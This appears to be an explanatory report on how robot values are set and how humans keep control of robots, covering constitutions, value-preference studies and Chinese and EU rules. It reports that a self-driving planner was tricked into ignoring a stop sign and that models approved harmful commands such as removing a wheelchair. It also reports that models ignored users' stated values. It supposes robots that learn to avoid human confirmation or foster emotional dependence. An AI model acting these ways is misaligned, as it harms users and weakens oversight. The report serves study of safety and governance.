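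Sermanet and colleagues also ran a smaller test that was closer to a real attack. Other researchers had tricked an AI planner for a self-driving car into issuing dangerous commands, such as ignoring a stop sign. Sermanet and colleagues had a second model check seven of these commands. It rejected all seven with some constitutions, but also with no constitution when its prompt included an instruction to reason about examples first and a warning that the scene was real, so the independent check may have mattered more than the written rules.

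The benchmark's human labels are another limitation. People labelled 1,140 of the 2,273 instructions in the evaluation set. Sermanet and colleagues call this "human voting", but in their main text they don't say who the voters were or how they were chosen. The 84.3 per cent agreement is therefore with unknown people, mostly about AI-generated pictures. Who voted matters little for the chainsaw, since nearly everyone would give the same answer, but it could matter a great deal for a secret between a mother and a daughter.

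Google DeepMind released a second version of ASIMOV in September 2025. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes new tests that use generated videos of scenes that turn dangerous and include limits that depend on the robot's body, such as how much it can lift. These are useful improvements for a safety test, but they don't address disagreements about what the robot should value.

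### Why the team rejected a universal constitution

Sermanet and colleagues do not recommend any of their constitutions for every robot, because laws, cultures and workplaces differ. A factory may want robots to stop moving when a person approaches, while a hospital needs them to work beside people. One generated rule read "I should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision", which would severely limit most robots but might suit some healthcare settings. In a live demonstration over a video call, the model objected to cutting a banana because it was fragile and an egg because it was a living thing. The team saw the first objection as a lack of common sense and the second as a moral question on which people differ.

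Under one proposal, the people affected in each setting would vote on how a robot should behave, and each organisation using a constitution would have to arrange the vote itself. The proposal leaves the organisation to decide who counts as affected. A care home could consult its residents, their relatives or its managers, and would probably get a different constitution from each group.

One of the generated constitutions supports both sides of the dispute over the pill. The mother can appeal to its rule to "respect the privacy and property of others", and her daughter to its rule to report concerns "to the appropriate personnel". Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that their constitutions can contain conflicts and leave detecting them to future work. Until then, the preferences the model acquired in training determine which rule takes priority.

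### The values that models choose by default

Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Robot Values*, tested what those preferences are in situations where several actions are defensible. In one, a robot finds spilled water in a hallway and a woman crouched against the wall, crying. It could mop the floor before someone slips or try to comfort her.

AI models generated nearly everything in the test. They received profiles of real survey respondents from 64 countries, invented a household scene for each, and proposed actions based on values from Abbo and colleagues' framework and Li and colleagues' survey. The models then wrote how each person in the scene would react to each action, and labelled the action with the value it served. After automated checks, one researcher reviewed all the remaining images and removed the faulty ones. This left 8,707 scenes, averaging about seven actions each.

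Han and colleagues gave the scenes to ten vision-language models that roboticists use, and asked each to choose the most appropriate action. Each time a model chose an action, the researchers counted the value behind that action as having beaten the values behind the rejected ones. The models generally favoured safety and accommodation, which means fitting in with what people are doing. They tended to rank privacy and the protection of sensitive information low.

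No choice in this part of the test was wrong, so a low rank for privacy isn't an error. But the ranking shows that a model can have a leaning on privacy even when its developer writes no rule about it. In the pill case, a model that ranks privacy low would probably favour telling someone. That would put the mother at a disadvantage before anyone gave the robot an order, even if nobody at the company had considered the question.

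### When a user asks for different values

One possible remedy is to let users say what they want. Han and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to the prompt to prioritise a particular value, then checking whether the model picked an action that served it. The models complied in 65.3 to 79.7 per cent of cases when the requested value matched their default choice, but in only 13.4 to 24.6 per cent when it conflicted. In the conflicting cases, six of the ten models did worse than picking at random, which would have succeeded about 20 per cent of the time.

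Han and colleagues asked the models which action served which value, to check whether misunderstanding could explain their behaviour. Even when a model identified the value correctly, it followed a conflicting instruction only 15.9 to 29.3 per cent of the time.

Suppose the mother opens an app and selects "put my privacy first". If the robot runs on one of these models, the setting may do almost nothing in the cases she cares about. She could easily fail to notice, because the setting will usually seem to work if she tests it in a situation where the robot would have protected her privacy anyway. A company that tested it on equally easy cases could advertise it in good faith. A setting that doesn't work is worse than no setting, because she may trust it and confide in the robot.

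Training can reduce the problem. Han and colleagues fine-tuned one small model, training it further on examples from their own scenes. On new scenes, its compliance with conflicting instructions rose from 17.96 to 77.80 per cent. It also improved, though much less, on two tests of values that did not involve robots.

Fine-tuning takes data and access to the model, so the mother can't do it herself. Her power to choose the robot's values depends on the developer training it to accept her choice. The fine-tuned model learned to follow whichever value the prompt names, not to favour privacy. If the daughter controls the settings, the same training makes the robot better at putting safety first over her mother's objections.

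These results may not apply to every robot. Most of the ten models were small ones that anyone could download, with two to eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The leading commercial models of 2026 are far more capable and may follow such instructions better. But robots often need small models, because a large one can take too long to answer.

The scenes were also artificial. AI models labeled each action with the value it served, although two of the researchers checked a sample of the filtering and mostly agreed with it. The planners only chose from a written list and didn't move anything. A real robot has to generate the discreet option itself, and it may get several chances to change its action as the woman reacts.

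The results also raise doubts about constitutions, since a constitution is another instruction in a prompt. A rule that puts privacy first may have little effect on a model that ranks privacy low. Constitutions probably work better in a separate checking step, as in AutoRT, where the model only has to recognise a violation. But a check can only reject bad plans, so if telling the daughter and keeping quiet both pass, the planner's default preference will decide between them.

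### Discriminatory and unlawful plans

A robot that follows instructions more faithfully will also follow bad ones unless something stops it. Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues tested this in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025). They gave language models robot tasks that mentioned personal characteristics such as ethnicity, religion or disability, and compared the answers. Some outputs labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people. They also asked the models whether a robot should carry out various harmful commands, and every model approved at least one that could cause serious harm. Several approved removing someone's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane.

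A rule against injuring humans may not stop a robot from taking away someone's cane, because doing so doesn't touch the person's body and a model could classify it as tidying up. Someone who relies on a cane would see the harm at once, which is a practical reason to include disabled people when writing the rules.

The models wrote answers, but no robot acted on them. The team first released the work in 2024, and newer models may refuse more of these commands. The findings are most useful as a list of commands that developers can test on their own systems before selling them. Hundt and colleagues argued for routine risk assessment of this kind.

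### Anthropic's constitution and the objection to company authorship

The most detailed argument over who may write such rules concerns a chatbot. In January 2026 the American company Anthropic published a long constitution for its AI model, Claude. Anthropic uses it mainly to train Claude to behave as it describes, whereas the model in AutoRT reads its rules before each task. A customer therefore can't delete the trained behaviour as she could delete a rule from a prompt.

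Anthropic preferred to explain its thinking and cultivate good judgement, with a few absolute prohibitions, because rigid rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. A narrow rule could also teach the wrong lesson. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone is upset might come to put protecting itself above the person's needs. Anthropic claimed the final say on safety because current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing the model, not because it considered itself especially wise. It conceded that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure.

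Unlike AutoRT's constitution, the document ranks the people who give instructions. Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then the businesses that build products with it, then the people who use those products. The order isn't absolute. A business may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests, for instance by having it harmfully deceive them or illegally collect their data.

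If a robot maker used Claude as a planner, the mother could appeal to these protections, but they wouldn't settle her case. She and her daughter would probably both be users, and the constitution lets the business, here the robot maker, decide how much authority each user has.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri had already set out the main objection to company authorship in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), which discussed Anthropic's earlier method. He credited Anthropic with making its principles explicit. But he argued that a text written by a company lacks democratic legitimacy, however good its contents, and that general principles do little to explain a particular decision. He wanted ordinary citizens to deliberate on the principles, and "AI courts" to build up case law showing how the principles apply.

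Anthropic's answer doesn't resolve his objection. Legal responsibility for a product gives a company good reason to control how the product behaves, but much weaker reason to settle moral questions for people who never bought it, such as a visiting care worker. But a company has to train its model on something while the citizens deliberate, and a published text at least lets outsiders find the passages they object to.

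The courts in Abiri's proposal may be more useful for robots than the rest of it. Both sides in the pill case can already cite a principle, so a published decision on a similar case would help more than another principle, especially if the court explained how the drug or the patient's state of mind affected its decision.

### Constitutions written by the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot by proposing rules and voting on each other's proposals. Saffron Huang and colleagues reported the results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. A model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution and did about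 as well on tests of language and mathematics.

The experiment shows that the public can write usable rules. Anthropic still controlled much of the process, including whom to invite, which proposals to exclude and how to turn the rest into principles for training. It later adopted a principle on disability rights from the project for its Claude 3 models. The company was free to take one principle and leave the others, as Abiri's objection predicts.

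None of this work involved a robot. Anthropic wrote its 2026 constitution for its general-purpose Claude models, and the American volunteers were thinking about a chatbot. Sermanet and colleagues tested their constitutions on questions and in a video call. They proposed, but did not build, a robot with an independent "safety brain" to enforce a constitution. AutoRT's robots did use a constitution, but engineers wrote it for their own offices.

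A public constitution for home robots would have to address people who want different things from the same robot at the same moment, a difficulty the chatbot project mostly avoided. A chatbot usually talks to one person at a time, so a majority can reasonably ask it to be honest and polite to everyone. A national vote could establish that robots must not report a competent adult's secrets without her consent, which would help the mother a great deal, but it could not establish whether she is still competent or whether she can safely skip this pill. A vote within the household, as Sermanet and colleagues' proposal might suggest, would end in a tie.

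## 2024–2026: operator control becomes a legal requirement

Between 2024 and 2026, China and the European Union both worked on laws about what robots should do, and both returned to the European roadmap's idea that a person should be able to limit a robot's autonomy. In December 2026, most Chinese texts on robot ethics were still advice or plans. The EU had passed its laws, but the duties that matter most for robots start between January 2027 and August 2028, and some may never apply to a robot in a private home.

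### Shanghai gives the developer a switch

The first Chinese text is the World Artificial Intelligence Conference's *人形机器人治理导则*, or "Guidelines for Humanoid Robot Governance", which the conference's law forum published in Shanghai in July 2024. OODA Loop, a news digest, credits it to five Shanghai organisations, including the city's law society and its AI industry association. Signatories follow it voluntarily. Seven of its thirty articles promote the industry, for example by calling for more investment, and six deal with managing risk.

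Under Article 22, developers should build in a "background interrupt" that lets them halt a robot. The Chinese and English versions differ on when it can be used. In the Chinese version, the interrupt is for cases where the user can't control the robot and it is breaking, or may be about to break, the law or ethical norms. In the English version, it is enough that the user has lost control or that the robot may break a law or an ethical standard. Under the English version, a company that disapproves of how an owner is using a robot could therefore stop it even if the owner is fully in control.

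Whether the developer's power to stop a robot is alarming depends on the robot's owner. The 2006 roadmap had no remedy for an operator who means harm, and this power is a partial one. If a man used a care robot to keep his mother in her room, the company could stop the robot, but only if somebody told the company. But the developer also decides what counts as an ethical violation, and the article provides no way to appeal.

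China's earlier norms for AI in general, announced in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), gave users the right to halt an AI system at any time. Under the Shanghai guidelines, users mainly have duties, such as taking part in training.

### Standards before rules

Like South Korea's charter, the Shanghai guidelines are too general for an engineer to test a robot against. The next step was to plan technical standards. On 28 February 2026, a committee under China's industry ministry released a national standard system for humanoid robots and for AI that acts through a body. The system sets out which standards to write and how they fit together, but doesn't yet specify how to build a robot. According to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026), more than 120 research institutions, companies and industrial users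 developed it, and one of its six parts covers safety and ethics.

The ministry followed with a draft guideline in August. It aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including ethical limits on developing and using humanoids (周, 2026, *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意*).

The people who write such standards come mostly from the industry. In an earlier plan for a humanoid standards committee (*工业和信息化部人形机器人标准化技术委员会筹建方案*), China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed industrial and technical experts from companies, research institutes and universities as members. It reserved no places for patients, care workers or consumers.

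### The science ministry on stopping and taking over

The most detailed Chinese text on operator control is a set of ethical guidelines for research on intelligent robots, which the science ministry issued on 30 November 2026. A subcommittee of the national science ethics committee wrote them. ITHome's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则* reports that the guidelines define an intelligent robot as one that senses its surroundings, makes decisions and carries out tasks flexibly in disorderly or changing places. This definition covers wheeled care robots as well as humanoids, but not a welding arm that repeats one movement behind a fence.

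The guidelines are advisory. Research institutions and their staff may use them for reference, according to the People's Daily article *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力* (谷, 2026). They may still carry some weight because they supply criteria that ethics committees can use. Since 2023, China has required these committees to review certain research, including work on highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people.

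温 (2026), in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*, lists what developers should provide:

- a way for people to pause the robot, adjust what it is doing or end its operation;
- a mechanism for switching control from the robot to a person;
- for robots that go on learning or adapt their own behaviour, a stated boundary between what the robot decides and what a human supervisor decides;
- for the same robots, set points at which a person has to confirm before the robot continues.

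The developer of a medication robot that keeps learning might state that the robot may remind the 84-year-old woman about her pill on its own, but may not contact anyone outside the house on its own. A message to her doctor would then be a confirmation point, so the robot would draft the message and wait for approval. If a person took control, the robot would stop making plans until that person handed control back. "Adjust" is a useful addition to "pause" because a supervisor could tell the robot to remind her less often without switching it off.

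ITHome adds that a robot's degree of autonomy should determine how strictly people supervise it. The developer should reassess the risks after a major update, a new function, an increase in autonomy or a move to a new setting.

This improves on the roadmap, which let an operator step in whenever correct behaviour was "not guaranteed", because someone now has to write down the limits before the robot starts work. Under the guidelines, developers should also monitor whether a robot's learning makes supervision less effective. For example, a robot that gets higher scores for finishing jobs quickly could learn to avoid situations in which it has to wait for a person.

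The published accounts refer only to "humans" who supervise, authorise and confirm. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calls the principle "human primacy", which ranks people above robots but not above one another. In the pill case, the mother would refuse to confirm the message and her daughter would confirm it at once. The confirmation point protects the mother only if the developer sends the request to her.

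### Values that the state sets itself

The science ministry set some values itself and left others to developers and families. A robot should carry an obvious sign that it is a robot, and it may not imitate a human so closely that people mistake it for one. Developers of robots for children, older people or disabled people should carry out a special risk assessment and guard against dependence and emotional manipulation. A robot meant for long-term companionship needs to give the user a way to end the relationship.

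The ministry also told developers not to make longer use or stronger attachment an optimisation objective, the score that training tries to raise. A companion robot trained to maximise the minutes a woman spends talking to it may learn to be good company. It may equally learn to sound hurt when she says goodbye, or to make her daughter's visits seem less appealing, even if nobody at the company intends this.

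A ban on training robots to maximise attachment is easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation, because an inspector can ask to see what the company trained the robot to maximise. In Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment, the choice of score determined whether a robot helped or deceived. But a company could train a robot on something that tends to accompany attachment, such as subscription renewals, and get much the same behaviour.

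The Shanghai guidelines had relied on public education to prevent emotional dependence. The science ministry moved that duty from users to developers, who can do more to prevent it.

### The proposal for a compulsory standard

On 2 December 2026, two days after the science ministry's guidelines, the industry ministry proposed a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. Reports differ on how far the proposal had got. Head Topics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* describes "draft rules" open for public feedback. Xinhua's reporters 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, describe an earlier stage, in which the ministry asked for comments on a project to write the standard. unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026) confirms that the standard is neither final nor in force.

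The public could comment on this and eight other planned standards from 3 to 9 December. 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026) and the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color report that the plan allows 18 months to write them. If the ministry approved the project immediately, the text would be due in about June 2028.

The plan lists the standard's contents in detail, which is probably why some journalists mistook it for a draft. According to Xinhua, a humanoid would have to indicate that it is a robot the whole time it is on. It would need a button that turns off its emotional mode with one press, and the user would have to actively confirm any intimate physical contact. The robot could not induce emotional dependence, and the standard would restrict "excessive" emotional companionship. The robot would also have to protect people automatically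 in private settings, encrypt biometric data such as face scans, and delete data within set time limits. Whoever scraps the robot would have to destroy its data irreversibly.

ABC Color reports two of these points differently, saying that the robot identifies itself when someone switches it on and deletes data when the user asks. In a home, if the robot identifies itself only when switched on at breakfast, a woman with dementia may not remember by the afternoon. A deadline for deletion would also protect people who wouldn't know to ask, such as a visiting care worker. Xinhua's version is probably more reliable, since ABC Color was relying on Xinhua.

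The reported contents include little on operator control. The user can turn off the emotional mode, but no listed item requires that someone be able to pause the whole robot or take control of it. The planned standards on mechanical and electrical safety may cover stopping. So China's fullest provisions on operator control are advisory, while the standard it intends to make compulsory is mostly about building values into the robot.

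### Whose values are in the standard

Some of those values may serve the state as well as the user. Head Topics reports that researchers and people on Chinese social media linked the limits on companionship to falling marriage and birth rates, suggesting that officials don't want single life to become too comfortable. Earlier in 2026, China had restricted emotional dependence on chatbots and banned minors from having virtual partners. The demographic motive is speculation, and there are other good reasons for such limits. Nancy Dai, who studies how people interact with AI at City University of Hong Kong, welcomed the proposal and singled out consent to intimate contact, which is rarely an issue with AI that has no body.

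A ban on inducing dependence is easiest to defend when a company profits from a design the user doesn't understand, but a limit on companionship itself is harder to defend. A widow who knows her robot is a machine may still prefer its company to an empty house, and under the plan somebody else would decide how much of its company is excessive. The button for the emotional mode gives her some control, but if her daughter can press it too, the widow could lose a companion she wanted to keep.

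Three large manufacturers of humanoids, UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, are taking part in the drafting, along with public bodies and universities. As in South Korea, their participation does not prove that they influence the result. The manufacturers' knowledge is useful for deciding which functions belong to an "emotional mode" and what the robot should do when a person turns that mode off mid-conversation. They will also help turn "excessive" into a limit that a laboratory can test, and a generous limit would help their sales.

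Their interest in the result is growing. China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expected to pass 100,000 for the year, according to Global Times (2026). A UBTech brand launched a humanoid called the U1 in June. When the ministry publishes a draft, readers can compare it with the list of December 2026 and see which limits are weaker. The press reports name no organisation of older people, patients or care workers among the drafters.

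### A code on every robot

The proposed standard would also give each humanoid a unique code that nobody can alter. A separate draft regulation, which the industry ministry published for comment on 6 November, would require a code on every kind of robot, including factory arms, according to ITHome's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码* (2026). The code identifies the manufacturer, the product and the individual machine. It follows a national standard that is normally voluntary but would in effect become binding once a regulation refers to it.

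By May 2026, a Chinese registration platform had given codes to more than 28,000 humanoids from over 100 companies. The roadmap had recommended such identification numbers, but its contributors could hardly have expected this scale. None of the named parts of the code identifies an owner, so a pedestrian knocked over by a robot could find out who made it but might still need the platform's help to find out who owns it.

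### Article 14 and the person who oversees

The EU has no ethics standard for humanoids. Its AI Act of 2024 covers some robots and leaves out others, depending on what their software does. Article 14 of the act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The company that puts such a system on the market has to design it so that a person can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as the situation requires, that person must be able to:

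- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much;
- disregard, override or reverse what the system has decided;
- stop it with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The "safe state" wording covers robots that can't simply freeze, a case the roadmap overlooked. The point about trust describes what went wrong in Uber's test car in Tempe. However, a warning in a manual would probably not have made Rafaela Vasquez put down her phone.

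The act is also clearer than the roadmap about who the operator is. An organisation that uses a high-risk system, which the act calls a deployer, must have it overseen by people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A care home would have this duty. But someone who uses an AI system for a personal, non-professional purpose isn't a deployer, so the act doesn't require the 84-year-old woman or her daughter to appoint a competent overseer for a robot in the woman's own house. If the company's staff supervise the robot, the duty might fall on the company.

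Many home robots may not be high-risk. An AI system is high-risk if it keeps a regulated product safe and that product needs an independent check, or if the act lists its use. The list includes hiring and border control but not housework. It also includes recognising emotions from biometric data, so a companion robot that detects sadness in someone's face would be high-risk.

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The compromise behind the law also appears to stop these duties from applying directly to machinery and to let the European Commission add AI requirements to the machinery rules instead. Requirements like those in Article 14 may therefore apply to many robots through the machinery rules.

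Other parts of the AI Act already apply. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that manipulates people, or exploits weaknesses due to age or disability, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026, it has also required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A robot that gradually makes a lonely man fond of it might break neither rule, but a developer that trained it to do so would be ignoring the Chinese guidelines.

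### A supervisor who may only stop the machine

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, has the most specific rules on operator control. A machine that moves around by itself must, where relevant, have a "supervisory function" that sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position. These commands may work only when the supervisor can see the area where the machine is moving, directly or on a screen. The machine must not operate unless the supervisory function is active.

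The roadmap had left open whether its operator could take over a robot's arms or only slow and stop it. The regulation limits remote supervisors to slowing and stopping the robot.

Further rules cover machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. Such a machine must not learn to act outside its defined task and the space in which it moves, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Where relevant, it should tell its operators what it is about to do and why. It must also record data about its software's safety decisions and keep that data for a year. The regulation reserves these records for authorities checking whether the machine complies, so an injured person would have to ask a court for them under the EU's new liability rules.

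All of this concerns physical safety. A robot that reports every missed pill to the daughter could satisfy the regulation. The regulation also excludes household appliances covered by EU laws on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a manufacturer might well argue that a laundry-folding robot is a household appliance. If that argument succeeded, a warehouse robot would face stricter rules than one used in a home.

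### When the operator is a company employee

These laws treat the person overseeing a robot as a safeguard, but in a home that person may also be a stranger who can see inside through the robot's camera. SMARTmania reported that a 1X employee can steer the company's NEO robot once the owner has let them connect.

The Machinery Regulation has separate rules for steering a machine from a distance and supervising an autonomous one. This employee would be doing far more than a supervisor may do, but would be steering the robot, so the rules for remote control would apply. For instance, a remotely controlled machine has to stop if it loses contact with its controls. These rules protect people from being hit by the robot but don't limit what the employee may look at.

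The owner's permission is the main protection, but it is weak when the owner doesn't live with the robot. If the daughter bought NEO, she could approve a session from her office while her mother is getting dressed. The mother might notice the rings of light changing colour, but that helps only if she knows what they mean. A better design would require permission from whoever is in the room, or at least let that person refuse.

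1X also has a reason to want the sessions. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that the company needs data from customers' homes to improve the robot. An employee who helps with a difficult chore may therefore also be producing training data, and a customer who refuses every session gets a less capable robot.

China's proposed standard would require automatic protection in private settings, which could mean that the robot blurs its camera footage or turns away when someone undresses, whatever the owner has approved. It would also require informed authorisation for the use of data, but the reports don't make clear whether the owner or the person on camera must give it.

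In the EU, data protection law would give the mother and her guests some rights against the company. The law exempts what people do at home for personal purposes, but not what a company does with the images. A dinner guest could ask 1X what data it holds about her and, in many cases, have it deleted, but she would first have to know that someone in another country had watched her during the meal.

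### The five recommendations twenty years later

The table compares the roadmap's five recommendations with the position in December 2026. The EU entries also draw on the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most products that connect to a network and applies in full from 11 December 2027. It is unclear whether China's nine planned standards cover a recorder, because ABC Color lists one on "registro", which in Spanish can mean either logging or registration.

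| Recommendation of 2006 | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can limit the robot's autonomy | Advisory: pause, adjust, terminate and hand over control. Missing from the reported contents of the mandatory ethics standard | Binding from January 2027 for autonomous mobile machinery. Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 for high-risk AI, possibly through the machinery rules for robots. Uncertain for home robots |
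| Keys against inappropriate or illegal use | Voluntary: the developer's interrupt in the Shanghai guidelines. Keys are missing | Binding from December 2027: protection against unauthorised access. Missing: a check on authorised people who misuse the robot |
| A black box that records behaviour | Advisory: developers keep their work traceable and open to audit. A recorder in the robot may be planned | Binding from January 2027 for safety decisions by machinery that learns, with access for authorities only |
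| An identification number | Proposed: a unique code for every robot. Many humanoids already have one | Binding: a type, batch or serial number. Missing: a register of owners |
| Encryption and passwords for sensitive data | Binding: a general law on personal data from 2021. Proposed: encrypted biometric data, deadlines for deletion and destruction of data at scrapping | Binding: data protection law. From December 2027, also protection of stored and transmitted data, for example by encryption |
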